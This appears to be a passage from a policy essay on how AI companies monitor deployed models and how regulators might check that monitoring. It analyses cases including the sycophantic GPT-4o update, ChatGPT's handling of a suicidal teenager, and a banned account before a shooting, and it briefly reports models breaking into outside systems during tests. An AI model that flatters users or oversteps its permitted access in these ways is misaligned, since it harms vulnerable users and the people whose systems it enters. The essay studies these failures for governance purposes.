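The companies supplied most of the detail about the first three cases. Much of what is known about the other two comes from people suing OpenAI.

### Declines that customers noticed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, traced the complaints to bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected three models from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic eventually found three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, they sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken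 code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

User complaints about Claude's performance looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Willison also points out that Anthropic's privacy practices made the bugs harder to investigate. Anthropic said detailed reports from users helped it find them.

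A nightly test required by a prescriptive rule would probably have missed the early stages too. If a bug spoils 1% of answers, a test of 500 questions would include about five spoiled answers, and the score would fall by at most one percentage point, well within the usual nightly variation. A rule requiring a search for the specific symptom, such as stray characters, would work much better, but the regulator would have to know the symptom in advance.

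Anthropic said it would change its processes, but users were again the first to notice when Claude Code, its tool for programmers, got worse the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate causes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude did by default, because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had found slightly lower intelligence, and it accepted the trade-off. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
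- On 26 March it changed how Claude Code handled sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour. The program should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance on one measure. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

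The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took over a week to confirm the cause. Meanwhile, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

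A fixed test would have had trouble with these faults as well. If Claude normally solved 80% of coding tasks and the new instruction cut that to 77%, a comparison of 500 tasks before the change with 500 different ones afterwards would miss the drop about four times in five. A fixed test would always miss the idle-session bug unless it left a session idle for an hour in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's response resembles what a management-based rule would require. It identified the cause of each failure and revised its procedures. More of its staff now have to use the same version of Claude Code as customers, every change to the tool's standing instructions must go through a broad set of tests, and riskier changes will reach users gradually. No law required this, and Anthropic presumably acted because paying customers were angry. This is Coglianese and Lazer's scenario A, in which a company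 already has good reasons to look for a fault and fix it. Programmers who use a tool all day can tell when it has become forgetful, so we can infer little from this episode about how a company would handle a fault that its customers can't see, such as a wrong dose.

### An update that testers had doubts about

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

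OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller and unusually frank account. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

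Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release, so it had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the favourable results. It decided to release the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

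OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished the release on Friday and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it could tell something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints from users, so the problem was probably easy to detect.

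This was partly a failure to detect and partly a failure to act. The testers noticed something but couldn't say exactly what. A company can't cancel every release that feels slightly off to somebody, because testers presumably also have doubts about updates that turn out fine.

Requiring a trial with real users before each update wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI ran such a trial and relied on it when it overrode its testers. Requiring the company to track users' ratings wouldn't have helped either, because those ratings had contributed to the problem. A compulsory test for flattery might well have worked, but few legislators would have thought of flattery as a safety risk in early 2025. OpenAI itself says it hadn't yet realized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

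A management-based rule would have had a better chance of catching this problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Without understanding the training, an inspector could have compared that document with the list of pre-release tests and noticed that one of the company's standards had no test. OpenAI promised afterwards to add the missing test and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is testers' impressions.

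### Messages that software flagged for self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family discovered the conversations when they searched his devices and later sued OpenAI.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age.

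OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told ChatGPT about having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families in such cases are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

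If the family's figures are right, the main failure came after detection, though software can score a message without any employee seeing the score. The scores may also have been too low. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It also says OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company therefore had few ways to act on a flag except through the chatbot.

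The obvious candidate for a prescriptive rule that would have made a difference is a duty to respond with crisis hotline details, which Coglianese and Crum give as an example of a sensible fixed rule. The family alleged that ChatGPT often failed to offer such help (Fortune, 2025). But by OpenAI's account, it offered help more than 100 times, which evidently wasn't enough.

The family wants a stricter rule that would make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That rule would have cut off the most dangerous exchanges. It could also leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to, and it would stop a worried parent from asking what to keep out of a teenager's reach.

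The law could instead set a rule about patterns of messages, such as requiring a person to review any account with more than ten flagged messages in a week. On the family's figures, Adam's account would have exceeded that threshold before he died. But if one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users also exceeded it, OpenAI would have 500,000 accounts to review every week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,000 full-time staff. To choose a threshold, the regulator would need to know how many users would exceed each possible one, and OpenAI is much better placed to find out.

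A management-based rule could let OpenAI set its own threshold but require it to write down how it will respond when a child's flagged messages rise from two a week to 20. The company might choose a poor response, but it would at least have to choose one, and an inspector could then ask why it didn't involve a person. After Adam's death, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which give it another way to respond when a child's parents have turned them on.

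### An account that OpenAI banned before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Within two weeks, the public learned that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

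In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company had not told the police about the shooter's account. Automated software had detected the account and human reviewers had banned it, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral. The shooter opened a second account. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

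People suing OpenAI give a different account of the decision in June. They allege that the company's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part. The two sides disagree less about whether some staff were worried. The Peak, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that several employees urged senior leaders to alert the police.

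OpenAI set its threshold high to avoid the distress of police arriving at the homes of people who were not dangerous, according to Seek Your Sounds. Any threshold will produce some mistakes of that kind. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten of those users would go on to attack someone. If the company had to report every ban, the police would receive those ten names along with 9,990 others. They might struggle to identify the ten, just as investigators struggle with banks' defensive reports of suspicious transactions.

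Such a rule would have caught this case, though. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case illustrates the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A law that required reports only of "credible and imminent" threats, OpenAI's own wording, would probably have changed nothing, because the company had already applied that test and decided the account didn't meet it. Whether a report would have prevented the shooting also depends on what the police would have done with it.

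The case is awkward for management-based rules too. By its own account, OpenAI had a monitoring system with software, human reviewers and a threshold for action, and followed it. An inspector who only compared the records with the plan would have found nothing wrong in June. The fault, if there was one, was in the threshold, and finding it would have required someone who understood how people behave before they become violent.

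A duty to revise the system could also have helped. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts several months earlier to refine its criteria. The new criteria allow that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and under them OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. If the criteria changed before February, and OpenAI had applied them to its recent bans, it might have told the police in time. A management-based rule could require a company to re-examine old decisions whenever it changes its standards. Re-examining old records can reveal failures. In July 2026, Anthropic re-examined 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its models breaking into outside organisations' systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm.

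OpenAI's failure to detect the second account came after its decision not to act. A referral to the police in June would have made that failure matter less, because they would already have had a name. OpenAI has promised to improve its search for returning users, review its software's thresholds periodically and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

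### What outsiders can learn, and when

Outsiders still can't judge whether the decision in June was reasonable, because OpenAI hasn't published the conversations. It also refused to give them to the government of British Columbia, which sued in September (Weichel, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026). More than eight months after the shooting, the commissioner still hadn't received the documents.

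The province also says OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting, as planned, and didn't mention the account. OpenAI asked for a police contact the following day and says it approached the police on its own initiative.

Lawsuits have become one of the main ways the public learns details of such failures. Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to users. People who were at the Tumbler Ridge school then filed 30 more on a single day in September 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight American states sued OpenAI in one week in October. A complaint contains only one side's case, but it can make a company's internal records public. The Raine complaint, for example, is the source of the 377 flagged messages.

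Lawsuits are a poor substitute for monitoring. They usually begin after somebody has suffered serious harm, and that person or their family has to know that an AI system was involved. If the Raines hadn't searched their son's devices, they might never have learned what he discussed with ChatGPT.

### What incident databases can add

These five cases all became well known, so they may not be typical. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures. They started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release, and then removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes.

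Only 24 of the 480 failures, or 5%, came to light through a company's internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

The 5% figure may understate the share of failures that companies find themselves. An incident usually enters the database because somebody has published something about it. The entry for Tumbler Ridge, for instance, includes O'Leary's letter. A fault that a company finds and fixes quietly will probably never appear. Suppose companies found 900 of 1,000 failures themselves and only five of those became public, while journalists wrote about all of the other 100. The database would contain 105 incidents, and internal monitoring would account for about 5% of them, even though companies had found 90% of the failures.

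Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their source probably under-represents failures that companies resolved privately. A company's private records can give a very different impression. In the Microsoft study of cloud services, automated monitors reported about 62% of generative AI incidents. That figure is biased too, because it leaves out failures that never reached Microsoft's engineers, such as a wrong answer that the user believed. The share of all AI failures that automated monitors report is unknown.

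Mumtaz and colleagues also tried to measure whether companies had met their obligations. They used software to search each incident's reports for keywords and other signs that the company had done what nine provisions require. The provisions included Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act and parts of the EU's data-protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Of the incidents where the duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report.

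Mumtaz and colleagues measured something closer to how often published reports mention monitoring, so their result does not show that 77.1% of companies broke the law. A news story may leave out a monitoring system that exists. Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems under EU law, and it did not apply until August 2026, after nearly all of these incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement.

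Mumtaz and colleagues rated the company fully or partly compliant with Article 72 in 87.5% of cases where internal monitoring had revealed the incident, compared with 5.3% where outsiders had revealed it. But they used the way an incident came to light as one of their criteria for compliance. A company that found its own fault was therefore more likely to be rated compliant, so some of the difference would appear even if monitoring had no other benefit. The larger figure also comes from only 24 incidents. They add that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

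The study can't show whether prescriptive or management-based rules work better, either. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that binding obligations appear to outperform voluntary ones, but their figures don't support this. They rated 48.8% of incidents as highly consistent with NIST's voluntary framework, far more than complied with the binding AI Act. The most likely reason is that they counted withdrawing a faulty system towards consistency with the NIST framework. Withdrawals occurred in 57.5% of incidents, and newspapers readily report them. Most came after the harm and under outside pressure. Article 72 and the NIST framework are also both management-based, so comparing them would reveal little about prescriptive rules even with perfect data.

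Keyword searches are especially bad at distinguishing a failure to detect a problem from a failure to act on it. A story about the Raine lawsuit would probably contain words such as "flagged" and "monitoring", which the search software might count as evidence that the company was monitoring properly. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher would need to know when the first warning appeared, who saw it, what they decided and why. News reports rarely contain all four, but a company could record them for every serious warning, including the ones it decides to ignore.

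## What are the strongest arguments on each side for capable AI?

The best argument for management-based rules is that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might get wrong. The best argument for prescriptive rules is that a company allowed to set its own standard has reasons to set a low one. Both arguments are largely right, and the two sides agree on more than it may seem. Advocates of management-based rules usually accept precise reporting duties, and a leading proposal for stricter rules would still have developers write their own safety plans. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon governments should set minimum standards for those plans and who should pay for mistakes in the meantime.

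### The case for letting companies design their own monitoring

Coglianese and Crum would rather put AI on a leash than follow the popular idea of giving it guardrails. They argue that engineers can place a guardrail because they know where the road will go, whereas nobody knows what course a general-purpose model will take. The leash stands for a management-based rule, which leaves room to explore but works only while the company keeps watch over its own models.

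*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a capable AI model to a Swiss army knife. Developers build and train models in many different ways, customers find uses that nobody planned, and each use brings its own dangers. To write a rule for every danger, a regulator would have to foresee every use. Developers are often surprised by what their own models can do, so a regulator with less information is unlikely to foresee more.

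A fixed rule can fail to achieve its aim even when that aim is clear. A legislator who wanted to stop AI from discriminating might ban developers from using data about race. Coglianese and Crum point out that a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which may correlate with race. The ban could even do harm if it kept developers from finding and correcting the bias.

Performance tests work for an AI system with one job. An AI-assisted brake, for example, can be tested the same way as any other brake. But suppose a restaurant uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. Testing how many orders the model gets right would be easy. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about nut allergies, that test won't cover its most dangerous mistakes.

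Liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt somebody, so it doesn't require a regulator to foresee the harm. But it comes too late for the first victim, and it can be hard to decide who should pay. After the toddler's overdose, a court might have to choose among the developer, the pharmacy chain and the parent. It might also have to decide whether the wrong dose was foreseeable, although nobody can fully explain why the model gave it. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is "arguably the only regulatory strategy equipped to handle" so much variety.

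Their argument is stronger against rules about building models than against rules about monitoring them. They have in mind prescriptive rules that would tell developers how to design and train an algorithm, and they are probably right that no such rule would suit every model. But a duty to keep flagged conversations for 90 days works equally well for any design. The variety of uses is a better reason for flexibility in monitoring, because what a company should look for in those conversations depends on how the model is used.

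Coglianese and Crum allow targeted prescriptive rules, such as the crisis-hotline response, but they would still require the company to look for problems in the areas those rules cover. The Raine case supports this requirement because, by OpenAI's account, a check of whether ChatGPT had offered help would have found nothing wrong. They would also place stricter requirements on AI tools with a bad record, such as more frequent monitoring or the regulator's approval of the company's plan.

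They worry most that companies under their proposal will "go through the motions" and produce plans that nobody uses, as some meat plants and a Canadian railway did. They therefore want regulators or outside auditors to check the companies' work, and they say regulators will need plenty of money and talented staff. If a government can't provide these, the case for management-based rules is much weaker.

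Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position by asking several questions about each proposed duty: how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty companies need, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They then ask who has the knowledge to fill in the details. They applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023.

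One of the nine is preventing and monitoring misuse, which includes having people or software review usage logs, keeping the logs for an appropriate time, and being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Schuett and colleagues think rules on this should be "quite abstract", because the best techniques are likely to change. For example, developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding good answers, but newer research suggested that altering a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. They would let standards bodies add a performance-based standard that sets a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards, and leaves the method to the developer.

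They think rules on reporting should be "quite specific". It is already fairly clear what information a government needs, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

The argument about changing techniques hardly applies to keeping records, and this part of the analysis covers only misuse. A parent who asks for a child's dose isn't misusing the chatbot, so this part offers little guidance on monitoring for wrong answers.

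Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, have regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They also recommend making the rules more detailed as good practices emerge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites their work and recommends a principles-based approach for the United Kingdom.

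Coglianese and Crum distinguish this approach from their own. They think a binding principle works much like liability, because it is too imprecise for anyone to measure compliance. In practice the two proposals are close, since Schuett and colleagues expect developers to comply partly by writing safety policies, which regulators would then oversee. The proposals differ more about the future, as Schuett and colleagues expect detailed rules to become more important over time, while Coglianese and Crum write that a management-based leash "will always be needed".

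American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles, starting in the 1990s. The specific rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and many people still thought them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues describe this history themselves, but they note that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, while AI regulators started out knowing less.

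### Do the seven assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues based their 2024 advice on seven assumptions about frontier AI, and said a more detailed approach might be better if any of them were wrong. Some of the assumptions have since proved more accurate than others.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing fast | True of the worst risks, less true of some everyday ones |
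| Many safety practices are still new | True of measuring risk, less true of company governance |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly true, because they have the models and the data |
| Developers' incentives don't match the public interest | True |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Less true of the US federal government than it was |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful |
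| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | True of the largest |

Whether experts can put numbers on the risks is a good test of how well anyone understands them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to do this for cyberattacks and biological weapons by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $100 million.

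They could fill in this formula only roughly for cyberattacks. They took worldwide damage from cybercrime to be about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and had to assume many of the other values. For biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to support any threshold, so a regulator who wrote a number into law for biological risk today would be guessing.

Legislators know from the cases of 2025 about some less catastrophic dangers, such as that a chatbot can flatter its users or mishandle a conversation about suicide. The law could at least require every monitoring plan to cover these dangers.

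According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how effective these frameworks are and notes that there are no standardised external audits.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues point out that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that a company's practice may differ from its written commitments.

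They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. So the newness of the field excuses a company for not knowing how to measure a danger, but not for failing to name the person who decides whether to withdraw a model, since it can copy that practice from other companies or older industries.

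Developers are still best placed to invent monitoring methods, because outsiders can't test a method on conversations they can't see. But users have discovered notable flaws that developers missed, and Anterola and colleagues, who work at a university and a non-profit centre, developed a way to compare thresholds. Schuett and colleagues fear that detailed rules would discourage companies from inventing better methods. An equivalency clause would reduce this problem where results can be measured.

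The assumption about regulators' expertise has changed most. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, still described the American government as short of technical expertise. By June 2026 OpenAI was arguing, in a blueprint for federal legislation, that the government had abilities no company could match, such as access to classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. That month the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of some of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay another, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

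This is good evidence that the federal government has some relevant knowledge and is willing to use its power, but weaker evidence that officials can judge a monitoring plan. An expert on nerve agents, for example, may not know how to sample a million conversations about children's medicines. OpenAI also had a motive to praise federal expertise if it preferred one federal law to many state ones.

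Management-based rules rest on the plausible but doubtful assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. American meat inspectors, for example, could check a temperature but couldn't tell whether the plan behind it was sound. To decide whether a developer's threshold for reviewing flagged messages is too high, an official needs much of the knowledge required to set the threshold.

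Comparing companies' frameworks may make a regulator's job easier. Stelling and colleagues, a team of six with no power to demand documents, found large gaps by reading the frameworks side by side. A regulator could do the same and ask each company why it lacks something its rivals have. However, Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Comparison also won't reveal a danger that every company has missed.

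### The case for detail

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), one of the fullest recent proposals for stricter rules, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every frontier developer's safety framework. In its framework, each developer would have to explain how it tests for each danger, why those tests are good enough, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. The regulator would review the standards periodically and could change the technical requirements, but it could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

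Several arguments support rules of this kind, or more detailed ones. One is a reply to Coglianese and Crum's point about variety. AI has countless uses, but a regulator writes rules for companies, and there are few frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten in the United States. These companies sell similar products, mostly chatbots, programming tools and access to their models for other businesses. A regulator could study all of them before writing a rule, which nobody could do for 5,000 meat plants.

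Ball and Ramakrishnan instead want the law to apply to large developers as companies, and they warn against relying on technical details that change quickly. Their example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly used less computing power than the bill's threshold.

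Having few developers to regulate also makes detailed rules less worthwhile, by Kaplow's reasoning. In the earlier example, a detailed rule about sampling paid for itself after 100 decisions. A regulator that judged seven developers once a year would need about 14 years to make that many decisions, so studying each company closely may be cheaper. Detailed rules about records are more worthwhile, because officials and companies would use the records all the time.

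A second argument is that developers have reasons to monitor less than the public would like. ARI says that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. They add that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or sensibly updated it, because companies don't always publish a list of changes and the reasons for them.

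Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues describe a possible race to the bottom, in which one company adopts a weaker standard and the others feel pressure to match it. Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that such measures protect society only if all the relevant organisations take similar ones. A common minimum standard could therefore help even a company that wants to be careful, because its rivals couldn't gain an advantage by adopting a weaker one.

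Schuett and colleagues agree that developers' incentives are a problem but doubt that this is enough to justify detailed rules. A company that wants to do as little as possible can obey the letter of a detailed rule and ignore its purpose. The meat plants that avoided running a more specific test after a worrying result did something like this. This argument is convincing against prescribing detailed methods but less so against setting minimum standards, because a company can easily run a required test badly but would struggle to hide that it had lowered a published threshold.

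Advocates of detailed rules also say that vague duties are hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they read used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They say this may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain, but that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's law.

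A management-based rule can partly fix this by requiring the plan to be precise. For example, it could require a chatbot developer to state how many flagged messages in a week will trigger a human review. An inspector could then enforce that number. But the company would still choose the number, and could choose a high one, such as 500.

This leads to what I would call the hardest problem for flexible rules, which is that companies choose thresholds that suit them.

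Several companies measure their risks against their competitors' models. Suppose two companies each let their chatbot give dangerous answers up to 10% more often than the other's. After ten rounds of adjustment, the rate could be about 2.6 times what it was, with both companies still following their own policies. Ziosi and colleagues found that other companies compare a new model with human performance or with their own previous model, so "acceptable" can mean something different at each company.

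The reply is that regulators often don't know the right threshold either, as the attempt to set one for biological weapons showed. But a regulator could still reject an obviously lenient threshold without knowing the exact right one. It could also forbid companies to set thresholds by comparison with their rivals.

The argument for common formats has the fewest opponents. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold was based on what a model could do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's was based on how much extra harm a model could cause. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The same model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and a regulator couldn't easily tell which company was being more cautious.

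A rule could require every developer to report, in a common format, how many health conversations its chatbot had, how many its software flagged, how many a person read and how many contained dangerous advice. If one company confirmed a danger in one in ten conversations it read and another in one in 1,000, the regulator would have reason to ask why. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies can learn to score well on a required measure without reducing the real problem. That is a reason not to judge a company by these figures alone, but a weak reason to let every company count differently.

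Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is a problem for advocates of flexibility, because finding such risks is the main job that Coglianese and Crum want to give companies. The frameworks were largely voluntary, so a law might produce better results, but given these scores it would have to require the search explicitly.

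ARI calls for a "rules-based" law, but its proposal is mostly a tight management-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Developers would still write their own frameworks and choose many of their own tests, but the government would decide what counts as good enough.

### Which kind of rule favours large companies?

Critics could argue that either kind of rule protects large companies from competition. A large developer has lawyers and safety researchers to write the plan that a management-based rule requires, while a start-up may have neither. Schuett and colleagues' last assumption is that frontier developers can cope with uncertain rules because these companies have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars, which suggests that smaller companies might not cope.

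Detailed rules spare a small company the work of designing a system, but they can be expensive to follow. If every chatbot developer had to pay doctors $100 an hour to read 1,000 conversations a day, at two minutes per conversation, it would cost each developer about $1.2 million a year. That is about 12% of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 million, and about 0.01% for one that makes $10 billion. Large companies may also persuade the regulator to require a method they already use.

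Both objections are about fixed costs, which burden small companies more under either kind of rule. A government can reduce the problem by requiring less of small companies, as the American state laws do, or by exempting them. ARI would cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on a company's yearly spending on research or computing. Any such threshold needs regular revision, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says of AI thresholds in general.

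With these limits, neither objection is strong against laws for frontier developers. Both are more serious against the EU's rules on high-risk systems, which also cover small companies that make software for schools or recruiters. An equivalency clause might suit those companies best, provided they could afford the default method.

A country can also reduce competition in its own market by writing rules that differ from other countries' rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies might leave the British market if it imposed requirements they didn't already meet elsewhere. Detailed rules carry more of this risk because each country may require a different sample size, whereas two countries can easily accept the same monitoring plan.

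Neither side has offered figures for what monitoring costs companies of different sizes, so claims that one kind of rule would entrench the largest developers are mostly guesses.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether officials can recognise a bad monitoring plan, whether required methods go out of date within a year, whether developers weaken their standards when no law stops them, and how much compliance costs a small company. People on both sides could change their minds if they saw good evidence.

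Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because they are about who should bear the risk of a mistake. When a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants further development or deployment to stop until they resolve the dispute. If the safeguard turns out to be adequate, the developer has lost money and its customers have gone without a useful product. California's law lets the model stay in use while the Attorney General tries to prove a violation, so the public bears the risk that the safeguard is inadequate.

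ARI's rule that safety margins can never fall reflects a similar choice. It protects the public from a regulator that gives in to pressure, but if the regulator mistakenly sets a margin too high, companies and their customers will be stuck with it. Schuett and colleagues give more weight to the second danger, warning that premature rules could prevent good uses of AI. Coglianese and Crum likewise want regulators to compare an AI system's mistakes with those people already make. A chatbot that occasionally gives a wrong dose may still be better than whatever a parent would otherwise rely on at night.

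The right choice probably depends on the harm. Nobody can recover stolen model weights, so it makes sense to accept some unnecessary delays to prevent a theft. A developer can correct a badly worded health answer within hours of finding it, and strict rules could deprive millions of people of good advice. One could therefore reasonably want fixed minimum standards for securing a model and a more flexible rule for monitoring its health advice.

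## Who can check that a company's monitoring works?

Government inspectors, auditors hired by the company, licensed private verifiers and independent researchers could all check a company's monitoring. Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. The best field evidence on how to organise such checks comes from Indian factories, where auditors reported far more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. An honest auditor still needs a way to find failures the company has missed.

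### What a checker needs

A checker can ask whether a monitoring system exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it catches the failures it should. For the medical chatbot, the checker can answer the first question with little more than the written plan and a demonstration of the software. The second requires records of which conversations the software flagged, who read them, what they decided, and what the company changed as a result. These records have to include the alarms the company dismissed, because records of only the solved problems would make even a poor system look good.

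Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the records. People suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that its investigators wanted to call the police and that another team overruled them. If nobody at a company writes down such a disagreement, a checker will learn about it only by talking to the people involved.

A company could do well on both questions and still miss most of its chatbot's wrong doses. To find out, the checker could have independent doctors read a random sample of the conversations that the company's software had passed as safe. But if wrong doses are rare in those conversations, the sample might contain none even though the software had missed many.

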